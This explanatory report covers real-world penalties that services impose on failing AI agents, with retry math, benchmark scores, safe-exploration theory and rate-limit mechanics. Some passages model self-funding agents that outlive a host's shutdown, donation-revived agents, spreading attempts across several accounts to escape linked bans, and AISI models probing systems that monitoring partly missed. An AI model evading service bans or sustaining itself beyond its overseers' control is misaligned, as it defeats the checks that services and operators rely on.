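# Real-world systems that punish repeated attempts by automated agents

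## Why retries are free in tests and costly elsewhere

An unsupervised agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with no person checking or repairing its work. It may fill in web forms, run programs, send messages or spend money, and it can try again when something goes wrong. In a test environment, a second try takes little more than extra computing. After a failure on a live service, the service may impose a wait, close the account or keep the money, and a person who has noticed something odd may stop answering. How much such penalties hold an agent back depends mostly on how often it fails and how hard or expensive it is to return once a service has shut it out.

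An attempt is one try at a task or a step of it, and it ends in success, a harmless failure or a penalty. A reset returns the environment to its starting state after a failure. Resets are common in tests but rare elsewhere.

### Opening an account and renting a server

An agent might have to open an account with a cloud company and pay for one server. To test this, a developer builds a simulated company with a sign-up page, a customer database and a payment service that accepts an invented card number. If the agent enters the wrong phone code, the test program records a failure, restores the database and restarts the agent. The simulated company then has no record of the earlier attempt.

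Researchers reset the test environment between attempts partly for statistical reasons. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment for office work such as refunds and insurance claims. It restores the same starting data before every attempt and gives the agent a fresh, isolated set of tools, because attempts that share database rows or leftover side effects make the scores unreliable. Another reason is safety. An agent that learns by trial and error will try things nobody foresaw, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, sets a fixed rule that web agents able to take real actions must train on a copy of the site, never the live one. Otherwise an agent may press a real delete button thousands of times overnight.

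Even in tests, resets take time and can be incomplete. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents on phones, reports that a complete reset takes several minutes, so training mostly just returns the phone to its home screen and leaves other changes in place. Posts on social media can't be undone at all. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the same problem with databases and outside services, and adds that restoring only convenient states leaves out the ones in which a program most needs testing. In the cloud example, an inconvenient state would be a half-finished registration with several wrong codes already counted against it.

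On the live service, a new customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, must provide an email address, a password, contact details, a valid payment method and a phone number, to which AWS sends a code. Some applicants also meet a CAPTCHA, a test designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Activation typically takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours. In an older guide, AWS warned that banks occasionally reject its card check, and that it may email a customer for more information and review the account before activating it. An agent that does not read that email will see only an account that never starts working.

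AWS also limited how many times customers could enter a wrong phone code during registration. Those who exceeded the limit received the error message "Your registration cannot proceed at this time." AWS (2016) told them to open a support case so that staff could try to verify them manually. AWS does not state the limit in the article or in its Korean version.

Starting over with a new account may not help much. In a forum post headed *Phone number verification failing during AWS account signup in South Africa*, a customer reports that AWS blocked their account after several failed attempts, then linked a second account, opened under a different email address, to the same organisation and restricted its free allowance. The customer also says that three requests to support had gone unanswered. This is one person's unconfirmed complaint, and AWS may treat other customers differently. If it is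 accurate, AWS used its record of the first attempt against the second, whereas resetting a test would have erased that record.

### Counting any success, or every success

Two scores help distinguish an agent that can do a task from one that can do it reliably. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Programmers who use AI to write code favour it because they can run automatic checks on ten candidate programs and keep whichever works. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it for work where consistency matters.

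Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If it can retry without penalty, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). The same agent has only a 4% chance of succeeding on both of two attempts (0.2 × 0.2).

The same arithmetic applies to a task with two steps. If opening the account and paying for the server each succeed 20% of the time, an agent with one try at each step gets its server 4% of the time. Allowing ten tries at each step without penalty raises that to about 80%. If the service allows only three tries per step, the rate falls to 24%.

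Nobody knows an agent's true success rate in advance, so researchers estimate the scores from recorded trials. Given n trials of a task with c successes, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The benchmark then averages over tasks. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 20% succeeds in two of ten trials. Of the 45 possible pairs of trials, one contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 2%. Another 28 pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is about 38%. The true pass^2 is 4%, and the estimate is lower because ten trials are a small sample. Three successes would have given 7%, and over many such samples the estimates average out at 4%.

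The 89% figure holds only if every attempt has the same 20% chance of success. An average of 20% across many tasks could also come from an agent that always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest, and retries would not help that agent. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on 507 tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of single attempts, solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and solved 10.93% every time. If every attempt had had the same 51.70% chance, the model would have solved practically all of the tasks at least once and about two in a million every time. Some failures therefore persist across retries. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 13 models four times, and for 12 of them the best of four tries in a disturbed simulation was worse than a single try in an undisturbed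 one.

Like pass@k, pass^k as these benchmarks measure it gives the agent k fresh starts, so a failure lowers the score without making the next attempt any harder. This is true even of *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents for industrial maintenance, which uses pass^k on the grounds that repeated retries are impractical in that work. The usual scoring also doesn't separate minor failures from harmful ones. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a finding that graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that stops short and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

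Tests on live websites close only part of the gap. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sends agents to 144 real sites to make bookings, purchases and applications, and blocks the final request before it reaches the site's server. It excludes tasks that require phone codes, government ID checks or real payments that cannot be safely intercepted, so the AWS sign-up would not qualify.

Other researchers treat the sites' defences as noise. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) recommends minimising the influence of CAPTCHAs and request caps to keep comparisons between agents fair, and *TimeWarp* (2026) lists anti-bot measures among its reasons for avoiding the live web. This is sensible for ranking agents because, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, a failure on a live site mixes what the agent could not do with what the site did not allow. But for someone who wants to know whether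 an agent will get its server, the site's restrictions matter as much as the agent's abilities.

### Four kinds of penalty

The mildest penalty is delay. A rate limit caps the number of requests a service accepts in a period, and a server commonly answers a program that exceeds it with the status code 429, "too many requests". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools, should respond. If the server specifies a wait of a minute or less, the harness waits and tries again, up to a small number of retries. For a longer wait, it switches to another model or stops. If the customer has used up a paid plan, it never retries on that plan. Delay alone doesn't change the chance that each attempt succeeds. The agent with the 20% success rate still has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but if each failure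 adds a day's wait, the tenth try comes nine days after the first.

Exclusion ends further attempts under the same account, key, card or name. The familiar case is the lockout, where a service blocks an account after a set number of failed logins. The AWS cap on phone codes blocks a registration in much the same way. Services can also exclude a program by revoking its API key, the secret string that identifies a customer's program to an online service. The replacement cost, K, covers the money, time and lost standing involved in returning after an exclusion. K can be trivial, as when a site asks only for an email address, or very high, as when a service checks a passport and keeps a record of the name.

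*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) provides a controlled version of exclusion in robotics. It puts simulated robots that learn without resets into worlds where a single setting, from 0 to 1, controls how severe and widespread the irreversible states are. As the setting rises, learning collapses because the robots end up in states they cannot leave. The parallel is limited because websites are very different from a robot's environment, and an agent locked out of an account can still go elsewhere.

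With direct loss, the attempt itself uses up something the agent cannot recover. For example, a cryptocurrency payment to the wrong address becomes practically impossible to reverse after a certain point. Even ordinary use brings smaller losses, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that traditional blockchain wallets pay a fee on every transaction. Losses can also occur without a hostile service. In a trial of *SPOQ* (2026), a system that coordinates several coding agents, one runaway agent spent about $15 on model use before anyone noticed. Retries are especially risky after an ambiguous failure, where the agent cannot tell from the error whether the action took effect, because it may then pay twice for the same server.

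In the remaining kind, a failed attempt can alert other people, who then act in ways that make later attempts less likely to succeed, sometimes on services the agent has not yet tried. A payment company might put a fraud flag on a card, leading an employee to hold the next payment for review, or a supplier who has received one garbled order might ignore the second. This depends on someone noticing. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, let AI models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the activity. A more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts.

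One event can trigger several of these penalties at once. A declined card may delay the agent by an hour, raise a fraud flag and, after the third decline, get the account closed.

Engineers built most of these systems to prevent human fraud and overload, without AI agents in mind. AWS published its article on the cap in June 2016, years before language models could operate a website. Rate limits stop one customer's program from swamping a server that others share. In the typical case that *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) describes, a CAPTCHA company's script collects signs of how a visitor to a concert ticket site behaves, the company computes a risk decision, and the site decides what to do with it. These systems can penalize AI agents without identifying them. For example, a clumsy agent working for an honest customer uses up the same allowance of wrong codes as a thief who is guessing.

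### An agent that pays its own way

Penalties matter most when an agent has no sponsor to absorb them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that earns money and uses it to buy its own computing. To break even, the system's expected revenue must at least cover five costs combined: running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and the overhead of failures and retries. The paper describes this overhead as wasted model and tool calls and the like, which is roughly what a failure costs in a test. It treats exclusion separately. An agent tied to one host or one identity-checked account stops when someone shuts that down, however much money it has.

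In a hypothetical example, a job pays $10, each attempt costs $1 in computing, and an agent succeeds 20% of the time. It needs five attempts per job on average, so it spends $5 and keeps $5 despite failing most of the time. If each failure also carries a one-in-four chance of closing the agent's account, and a replacement costs $20, the four failures per job lead to one closure on average. The agent then spends $25 to earn $10. Under the same rules, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would spend about $1.70 per job, so closures would barely reduce its profit.

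Delay also costs such an agent money, because its bills continue while it waits. In the simulated world of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents pay for every model call and every day, earn a fee for each accepted task, and drop out when their balance reaches zero. It is less clear whether a zero balance would be final outside a simulation. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) argues that an agent running on a decentralised computing network only goes bankrupt when its money runs out, and that anyone can revive it with a small donation. A donation would replace the lost money, but it would not reopen a closed account or win back a customer who has stopped replying.

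Evidence that software can support itself may also come from tests where failure has few consequences. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), a thesis on file-sharing software that rents its own servers, tested the real program on replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and a server marketplace. The program spent money and copied itself as specified. Its income came from a mock source set at ten times the minimum the servers needed to survive, and the thesis leaves open whether real users would pay enough to replace that income.

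## Mathematical models of trial and error with penalties

If an agent can retry without penalty and each attempt has the same chance p > 0 of success, it will eventually succeed, however small p is. The short formulas below show how exclusion, lost stakes and delay change that result. Only the first ones assume that attempts are independent.

### Exclusion with no way back

Suppose an attempt succeeds with chance p, gets the agent permanently excluded with chance q, and otherwise fails harmlessly, so that the agent tries again. Call S the chance that it ever succeeds. A harmless failure puts the agent back exactly where it started, so

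S = p + (1 − p − q) × S, which gives S = p / (p + q).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, S is 67%. In the other third of cases, the service shuts the agent out before it succeeds. An agent that stops after n attempts succeeds with probability S × (1 − (1 − p − q)^n), which is 65% for ten attempts. Further attempts add at most two percentage points. If the service never shut agents out, ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time.

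Harmless failures do not affect the result. An agent with p = 0.02 and q = 0.01 also ends up at 67%, although 97 of every 100 attempts achieve nothing. A very unreliable agent can therefore do better than a fairly good one if its failures are milder.

An agent that can be excluded is less likely to finish a long task than a short one. Suppose a task has ten consecutive steps, and each attempt at a step has a probability p = 0.5 of success and q = 0.05 of an exclusion that ends the whole task. The agent gets through a single step 0.5/0.55 = 91% of the time, and through all ten 0.909^10, or about 39% of the time. Without exclusion it would always finish, after 20 attempts on average. For it to finish 90% of the time with the same p, q would have to be about 0.005, or one exclusion in roughly 190 attempts. The probability of finishing n steps is (1 + q/p)^(−n), which is close to e^(−nq/p) when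 q is much smaller than p, so doubling the number of steps lowers it about as much as doubling q.

### Paying to come back

Many exclusions are permanent only for the account. If the agent can return at replacement cost K, and each attempt costs c, then it needs 1/p attempts per success on average, and each attempt costs c plus a chance q of paying K. The expected cost per success is

(c + qK) / p.

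The earlier example of an agent that spent $25 to earn $10 uses this calculation, with c = $1, K = $20, and p = q = 0.2.

A poorly performing agent with p = 0.05, c = $0.10 and q = 0.2 makes 20 attempts and is excluded four times, on average, for each success. If K is $0.30, a success costs $3.20, most of which goes on the attempts themselves. If K is $200, a success costs $802, and all but $2 of that goes on replacements. For a job that pays R, the agent makes money only if K is below (pR − c)/q, which is $2 when R is $10. To break even on a $10 job at K = $200, it would have to cut its exclusion rate from one attempt in five to one in 500.

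The average also assumes that the agent can always afford another account. An agent with money for only m accounts in total has a 1 − (q/(p + q))^m chance of succeeding at least once. Here each account has a one-in-five chance of producing a success before it closes. An agent with $800 for replacements, which is about the average cost, can use five accounts, including its first, and has a 67% chance of at least one success. The other third of such agents would run out of money without succeeding. With $2,000 for replacements, the chance of success is 91%.

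Treating c as the same for every attempt is another simplification. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a Qwen model tried to rebuild scientific software by typing commands. Successful runs ended after a median of 58 turns, and failures attributed to the model ended after a median of 85, so an estimate of c based only on successful runs will be too low.

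### Stakes and waiting

When each failure uses up part of an agent's stake, the penalty limits how many times it can try. An agent with $1,000 that loses $250 per failure can try four times. If each try independently has a 30% chance of success, the agent has a 1 − 0.7^4 = 76% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to 97% if each failure costs $100, which allows ten tries, and falls to 30% if a failure costs the full $1,000. At $250 per failure, the agent needs $2,250, enough for nine tries, to raise its chance above 95%.

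Under a rate limit, the penalty is the cost of running the agent while it waits. Suppose the service accepts L attempts a day, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent costs D dollars a day to run. On average, success takes 1/(pL) days and costs D/(pL) dollars. At five attempts a day and p = 0.01, that is 20 days, or $600 at $30 a day. Half of such agents finish within 14 days, but one in twenty is still trying after 60 days, when it has cost $1,800. If the agent must succeed within ten days, its chance of doing so is only about 40%.

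An agent that faces both running costs and exclusions has a total cost of (c + D/L + qK)/p per success. The service sets L and influences K, while p depends largely on the agent.

### Some tasks fail every time

So far every attempt has had the same probability of success, p. Suppose instead that p = 0.4 for half of all tasks and the other half are impossible for the agent, perhaps because it can't read a certain kind of form. The agent still succeeds on 20% of first attempts. But its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 50%, compared with 89% if every attempt had an independent 20% chance. Almost all of those successes come in the first few attempts.

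Failures also persisted across retries in other benchmarks, as they did in the Thinkingbox trials. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, the model attempted about 3,000 tasks three times each. It solved 838 of them (27.9%) at least once and 129 all three times, and about 16% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had a 16% chance of success, the model would have solved 40% of the tasks at least once and only about a dozen all three times. It solved no tasks in 20 of the 46 task families. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on visual software work, found diminishing gains from retries in a much smaller sample. On 29 game tasks, an agent starting from a fresh workspace each time solved 11 on the first attempt, six more on the second and one more on the third. Independent retries at the first attempt's success rate would have solved about 22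 tasks rather than 18.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is a standard measure of the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than from luck within a task. At ρ = 0, all tasks are equally hard, and at ρ = 1, the agent either always or never solves a given task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models repeatedly on 99 coding problems and found a median ρ of about 0.74. Most problems were solved either almost every time or almost never.

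If each task's success chance comes from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1) with average s, and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, the chance that n attempts all fail is the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to n − 1, where α = s(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − s)(1 − ρ)/ρ. With s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.74, ten attempts succeed at least once 33% of the time, and a hundred attempts only 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the chance of total failure falls only as n^(−α) in this model, whereas it would fall exponentially with n if attempts were independent. Here α is 0.07, so ten times as many attempts cut that chance by about 15%.

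The beta model is also flawed because it includes no strictly impossible tasks and so predicts eventual success on every task, given enough attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends also fitting models that give some tasks a success probability of exactly zero, and warns that an apparent ceiling can have other causes, such as a faulty checker or too small a budget. A short run of attempts may not show which model is right, but both imply much the same strategy for an agent that is penalized for every failure.

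That advice is to give up early. When half the tasks are possible and q = 0.1 throughout, the agent eventually succeeds on 80% of the possible tasks and none of the impossible ones, so it succeeds on 40% overall instead of 67%. If it never stops, the other 60% all end in exclusion. With a replaceable account the result is even worse, because (c + qK)/p is infinite when p is zero.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are impossible and each attempt at the others has a 40% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After one failure, the chance that the task is solvable falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the chance that the next attempt works falls from 20% to 15%. After a second failure, the chance that the next attempt works falls to 10.6%. If success is worth $10 and each attempt costs $1.10 in total, the agent should stop there, because a third attempt has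 an expected value of $1.06 before costs. An agent that assumed a constant 20% chance of success would value every attempt at $2 and keep trying.

Correlated failure also changes which agent is better. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks (76%) at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model passed 17 (68%) at least once and six (24%) all eight times. Gemini is therefore better when retries are free, but Opus is better over eight attempts if any failure closes the account.

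### When one failure changes the next attempt

In the half-and-half example, attempts at any one task are still independent. The correlation arises only because the calculation pools easy and impossible tasks. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* emphasizes this distinction. Live services add a different kind of dependence, because a failure changes the conditions of the next attempt.

Suppose the risk of exclusion starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points with every failure, while p stays at 0.2. The agent succeeds on the first attempt with chance 0.2, on the second with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and on the third with 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.112. Over all attempts, its chance of success is 59%, lower than the 67% for a constant q of 0.1, even though the first attempt carries no risk. Four-fifths of the successes come in the first three attempts. A strict lockout after three failures is a more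 extreme version, with no risk until the third failure and certain exclusion then. The agent's chance of success is then 1 − 0.8^3 = 49%.

Holding several accounts helps only if the service treats them separately. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, an agent that uses five independent accounts one after another succeeds with probability 1 − (1/3)^5, or 99.6%. If the service links the accounts and bans them together, the probability falls back to 67%, however many accounts the agent has. Most cases probably lie in between. Let ℓ be the chance that an exclusion closes every account the agent has or could open. With an unlimited supply of accounts, the chance of ever succeeding is then p/(p + ℓq), which is the original formula with q replaced by ℓq. At ℓ = 0.5, this is 80%. Linking also raises costs. The clumsy agent that paid $3.20 per success at K = $0.30 would pay $14 if each exclusion closed ten accounts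 that it then had to replace.

Getting better at the task with each attempt helps the agent only modestly. If p, the chance of success on each attempt, starts at 0.2 and rises by 10 percentage points after every harmless failure, which is very fast, while q, the chance of exclusion, stays at 0.1, the chance of ever succeeding rises from 67% to 76%. The gain is small because most exclusions happen on the first two or three attempts, before the agent has learned much. Learning what triggers the penalty helps more. If one harmless failure taught the agent to avoid exclusion completely, it would succeed 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% is the risk of exclusion on the first attempt. Both versions assume that failures are informative, but an agent learns little from an error message that doesn't explain what went wrong.

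### Exploring where a mistake can be final

An agent on an unfamiliar service doesn't know p or q, and may only be able to learn which actions lead to exclusion by taking them. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other, so every mistake can be repaired.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They considered all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, including random ones, without restarts. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in all of these environments, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. This is a modest standard, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it once it can do no better from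 there.

They proved that any such agent will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent "incapacitated" if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity, with even a small fixed chance of working, to bring about its own destruction. An advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability for this to be true. The theorem also relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, that the true environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible.

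The proof begins with a course of action that the agent has tried some number of times and is inclined to drop. A second environment could be identical to the real one except that the next try would bring maximum reward forever, and everything the agent has seen would fit both. If the agent never tried again, it would permanently fall short in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee that it does well in all environments. It must therefore keep trying every course of action forever. If destruction remains possible, one of these has at least some chance ε of destroying the agent on each try, so the chance of surviving n such tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 1%, fewer than one agent in a hundred survives 500 tries. Unlike the agent in the formula p/(p + q), this one cannot stop exploring once it succeeds.

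The theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to do well in every computable world, and agents built on language models have no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent, which weighs its options by their probability, may also escape the theorem by giving up the guarantee. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks it 50% likely that the date never comes. Testing the second action immediately has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for staying with the first, so the test is worthwhile. But once a test at step 100 has failed, the agent puts the chance that the date never comes at 102 in 103, and another test is worth less than 0.46. It stops exploring and accepts that it may be missing the higher reward, much as the agent with the half-and-half tasks should.

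*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, although the share of rounds in which it asks must fall towards zero. The payoff in each round is the chance of getting through that round without an irreparable error, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round therefore has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The model also assumes "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

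Even so, any agent that asks this rarely is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one doesn't help in another. For instance, with 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the agent has no advice in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. In this construction, a wrong guess has on average only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but some 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the agent's chance of avoiding one to around 0.001%.

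The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to be learnable in a technical sense, roughly that it follows a pattern of limited complexity. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate pattern and shifts weight away from those that don't match the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor whenever a situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. Both its shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero, but they may do so very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds when n = 1 and about four trillion times as many when n = 10. Because this is only an upper bound, an actual agent might need far less help.

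*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee of survival to an agent that must also earn rewards in an environment without resets. The paper gives the example of two buttons, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand, so no learning method can ensure a good result. The agent needs errors it can recover from, prior knowledge or outside help.

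An unsupervised agent has no mentor, so it can rely only on whatever rules the service publishes and whatever checks its developers built in. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested checks of this kind in 144 scenarios with seven families of models. Their software pauses the agent before an action if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm the current state, or if nobody has authorised the step. It blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and let through 75–92% of authorised ones. Suppose, using the worst figure from each range, that it blocked 87.5% of the actions that would lead to exclusion and let through 75% of those that would succeed, and that a blocked action was a harmless failure. The agent with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 would then have p = 0.15 and q = 0.0125, and would succeed 92% of the time instead of 67%. The agent can resolve some pauses with one further check, but others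 require a decision from a person, and an unsupervised agent stops at those.

### Learning on a limited budget

An agent that isn't excluded may still run out of money before it learns which options pay. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown odds. Each choice gains one unit, loses one or changes nothing, and play stops when the budget, which starts at B, runs out. Unlike the $1,000 in fixed stakes, this budget grows with each gain. An agent that sticks to one option eventually goes broke with probability (chance of losing / chance of gaining)^B, or with certainty if losses are at least as likely as gains.

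The safest option and the most profitable one can differ. Suppose option A gains one unit 30% of the time and loses one 10% of the time, while option B gains one unit 60% of the time and loses one 30% of the time. B earns more on average, 0.3 units a round against 0.2. But for an agent that starts with four units, A leads to ruin 1.2% of the time and B 6.3%. An agent that knew the odds would begin with A and switch to B once it had built up savings.

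An agent that doesn't know the odds has to spend part of its budget learning them. In the ordinary problem without ruin, good methods try every option early and explore less later. Riou and colleagues show that with ruin, every method does substantially worse than some other method under some set of odds. They therefore look for a method that no other method beats under every set of odds. Their method splits the budget among the options and drops any option that has used up its share. Each time the agent's wealth passes a new threshold, it explores again with a larger budget. If the agent splits four units equally between A and B and never goes beyond those shares, its risk of ruin is (1/3)^2 × (1/2)^2, or 2.8%. If B is a losing option, the risk is 11%, compared with 1.2% for an agent that knew to stay with A.

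The analysis excludes cases where the agent has an option that never loses, such as sitting out. This exclusion would suit many businesses poorly, but it roughly fits an agent with a server bill, which loses money by doing nothing. The method also fixes the balance between survival and profit, whereas *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) lets the user choose how much profit to give up for a lower risk of ruin.

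### Why a free name still costs something

All of these models take K as given. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied the case where K appears to be zero because anyone can take a new name for free. They found that the other participants have good reason to penalize newcomers.

The model pairs players from a large population at random every round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see how each player has acted under their current name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

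Cooperation is easy to sustain when players have permanent names. They cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so cheating brings no net gain. If players can change names freely, however, one can cheat, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. Threatening to stop all cooperation after a single offence would deter this in theory, but then one accidental offence would end cooperation for everyone.

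A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" is stable. Newcomers cooperate, and established players cheat them just often enough to deter anyone from starting again under a new name. With α = 0.1 and very few mistakes, that is about 58% of the time. The average payoff per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947 points instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Free names thus lead to distrust of all newcomers, including honest ones.

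For an agent, the poor treatment of newcomers is part of K. A new account that costs nothing to open but earns nothing for its first ten days has a K of $300 if the agent costs $30 a day to run. At that K, the clumsy agent described earlier would spend about $1,200 per success. Accidental mistakes add to the cost, because under this convention a player who makes one has to start again as a newcomer. The paper's results assume error rates below 10%, and an agent that broke the rules more often than that would keep returning to newcomer status and never become established.

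An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would hurt poor players more than rich ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a payment hurts a poor player a hundred times as much as a rich one. Cheating gains 1 point, so a fee large enough to deter a rich player would hurt a poor one by about 100 points, while a poor player who stays for ten rounds can expect to earn only 10. Such a fee would therefore keep out most honest people.

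Their preferred remedy is a name that each person can obtain only once for a given community. A trusted intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the new name without seeing it, using a blind signature, so that nobody can connect the name to the person. People may still take ordinary free names, but others will distrust them. Nearly full cooperation then returns, and newcomers are no longer treated badly. Someone who loses such a name cannot buy another, so the first formula, p/(p + q), applies again.

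## Rate limits, account lockouts and revoked keys

Few online services issue identifiers that can't be replaced. Most first make a program that sends too many requests wait, and ban it only if it ignores the wait. They block access sooner after failed logins or leaked keys, though the rightful user can usually get back in.

### The token bucket

Many services cap requests with an algorithm called the token bucket. The service keeps a count of tokens for each customer. Each request removes one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate up to a maximum. A request fails if no tokens are left. Amazon's server rental service, EC2, uses this method. According to the European cloud edition of AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, the bucket for one type of read-only request holds up to 100 tokens and gains 20 a second.

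Suppose a customer with a full bucket sends 120 such requests within a second. The first 100 succeed and the other 20 fail. One second later the bucket has 20 tokens, enough for 20 more requests. If the customer uses those and then pauses, the bucket is full again after five seconds. If they instead keep sending 20 requests a second, every request succeeds, but the bucket never refills enough for another burst. In t seconds the customer can make at most about 100 + 20t requests, which is 1,300 in the first minute and 1,200 in each minute after that.

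AWS is stricter about requests that change something. For most of these, the bucket holds 50 tokens and gains five a second, but a few types allow only one request every ten seconds. Launching servers draws on two buckets, one that counts requests and one that counts servers. The server bucket holds 1,000 tokens and gains two a second, so a customer who wants 2,000 servers can launch half of them immediately but needs more than eight minutes for the rest.

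Limits like these barely penalize an agent for failing. In the earlier delay example, an agent with a 1% success rate took 20 days on average to succeed because the service allowed only five attempts a day. If each attempt took one request and the service allowed 20 requests a second, the average would be five seconds. Real tasks take many requests, but an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to generate its next action, so it is much less likely to hit the limit than a program stuck in a fast loop.

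AI developers use the same algorithm. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, written for customers who call its Claude models from their own programs, explains that all of an organisation's programs share its limits, so ten agents on one account do not get ten times the capacity. A limit of 60 requests a minute may in practice mean one a second. Anthropic also caps how quickly a customer's usage can grow. Suppose a customer's recent peak was 100,000 words a minute and the permitted step was 20,000. The customer could then use 120,000 in the next minute and 140,000 in the one after. (Anthropic actually counts fragments of words.)

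Anthropic may start new customers below its standard limits until they have built up some history, which it describes as part of preventing fraud and abuse. This resembles the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. An agent that lost its account and opened another would probably have lower limits on the new one.

### Status code 429 and how to retry

Every web server response includes a three-digit status code, and codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined code 429 for clients that send too many requests. The response should explain the limit and may include a Retry-After header stating how long to wait. In the paper's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour, and the client is asked to wait 3,600 seconds.

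Nottingham and Fielding left nearly everything else to the site. It can count requests to a single page, a whole server or a group of servers, and it can recognise a user by their login or a cookie. It doesn't have to send a 429. Answering every request uses up resources, so they allow a server under attack to drop connections instead. An agent whose connection is dropped cannot tell whether it hit a limit or the server is down.

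If the server doesn't specify a wait, programs usually use exponential backoff, in which each wait is longer than the last. A program that waits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds between requests makes seven requests in 63 seconds, while one that retries every second makes 64. AWS advises customers to set a maximum wait and a maximum number of retries, and suggests adding jitter, a random variation in each wait. Without jitter, a thousand programs that failed at the same moment would all retry together and probably overload the server again.

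Waiting only helps if the limit will lift soon, which a 429 does not guarantee. Anthropic also sends this code when a customer reaches the monthly spending cap, which is $500 on the lowest standard tier. That response has no Retry-After header, and every retry fails until the next month begins or the customer moves to a higher tier. An agent that hits the cap on 3 March could keep retrying for four weeks. If the customer has set a lower cap, reaching it produces a 400, the code for an invalid request, so an agent that checks only the code might rewrite a valid request.

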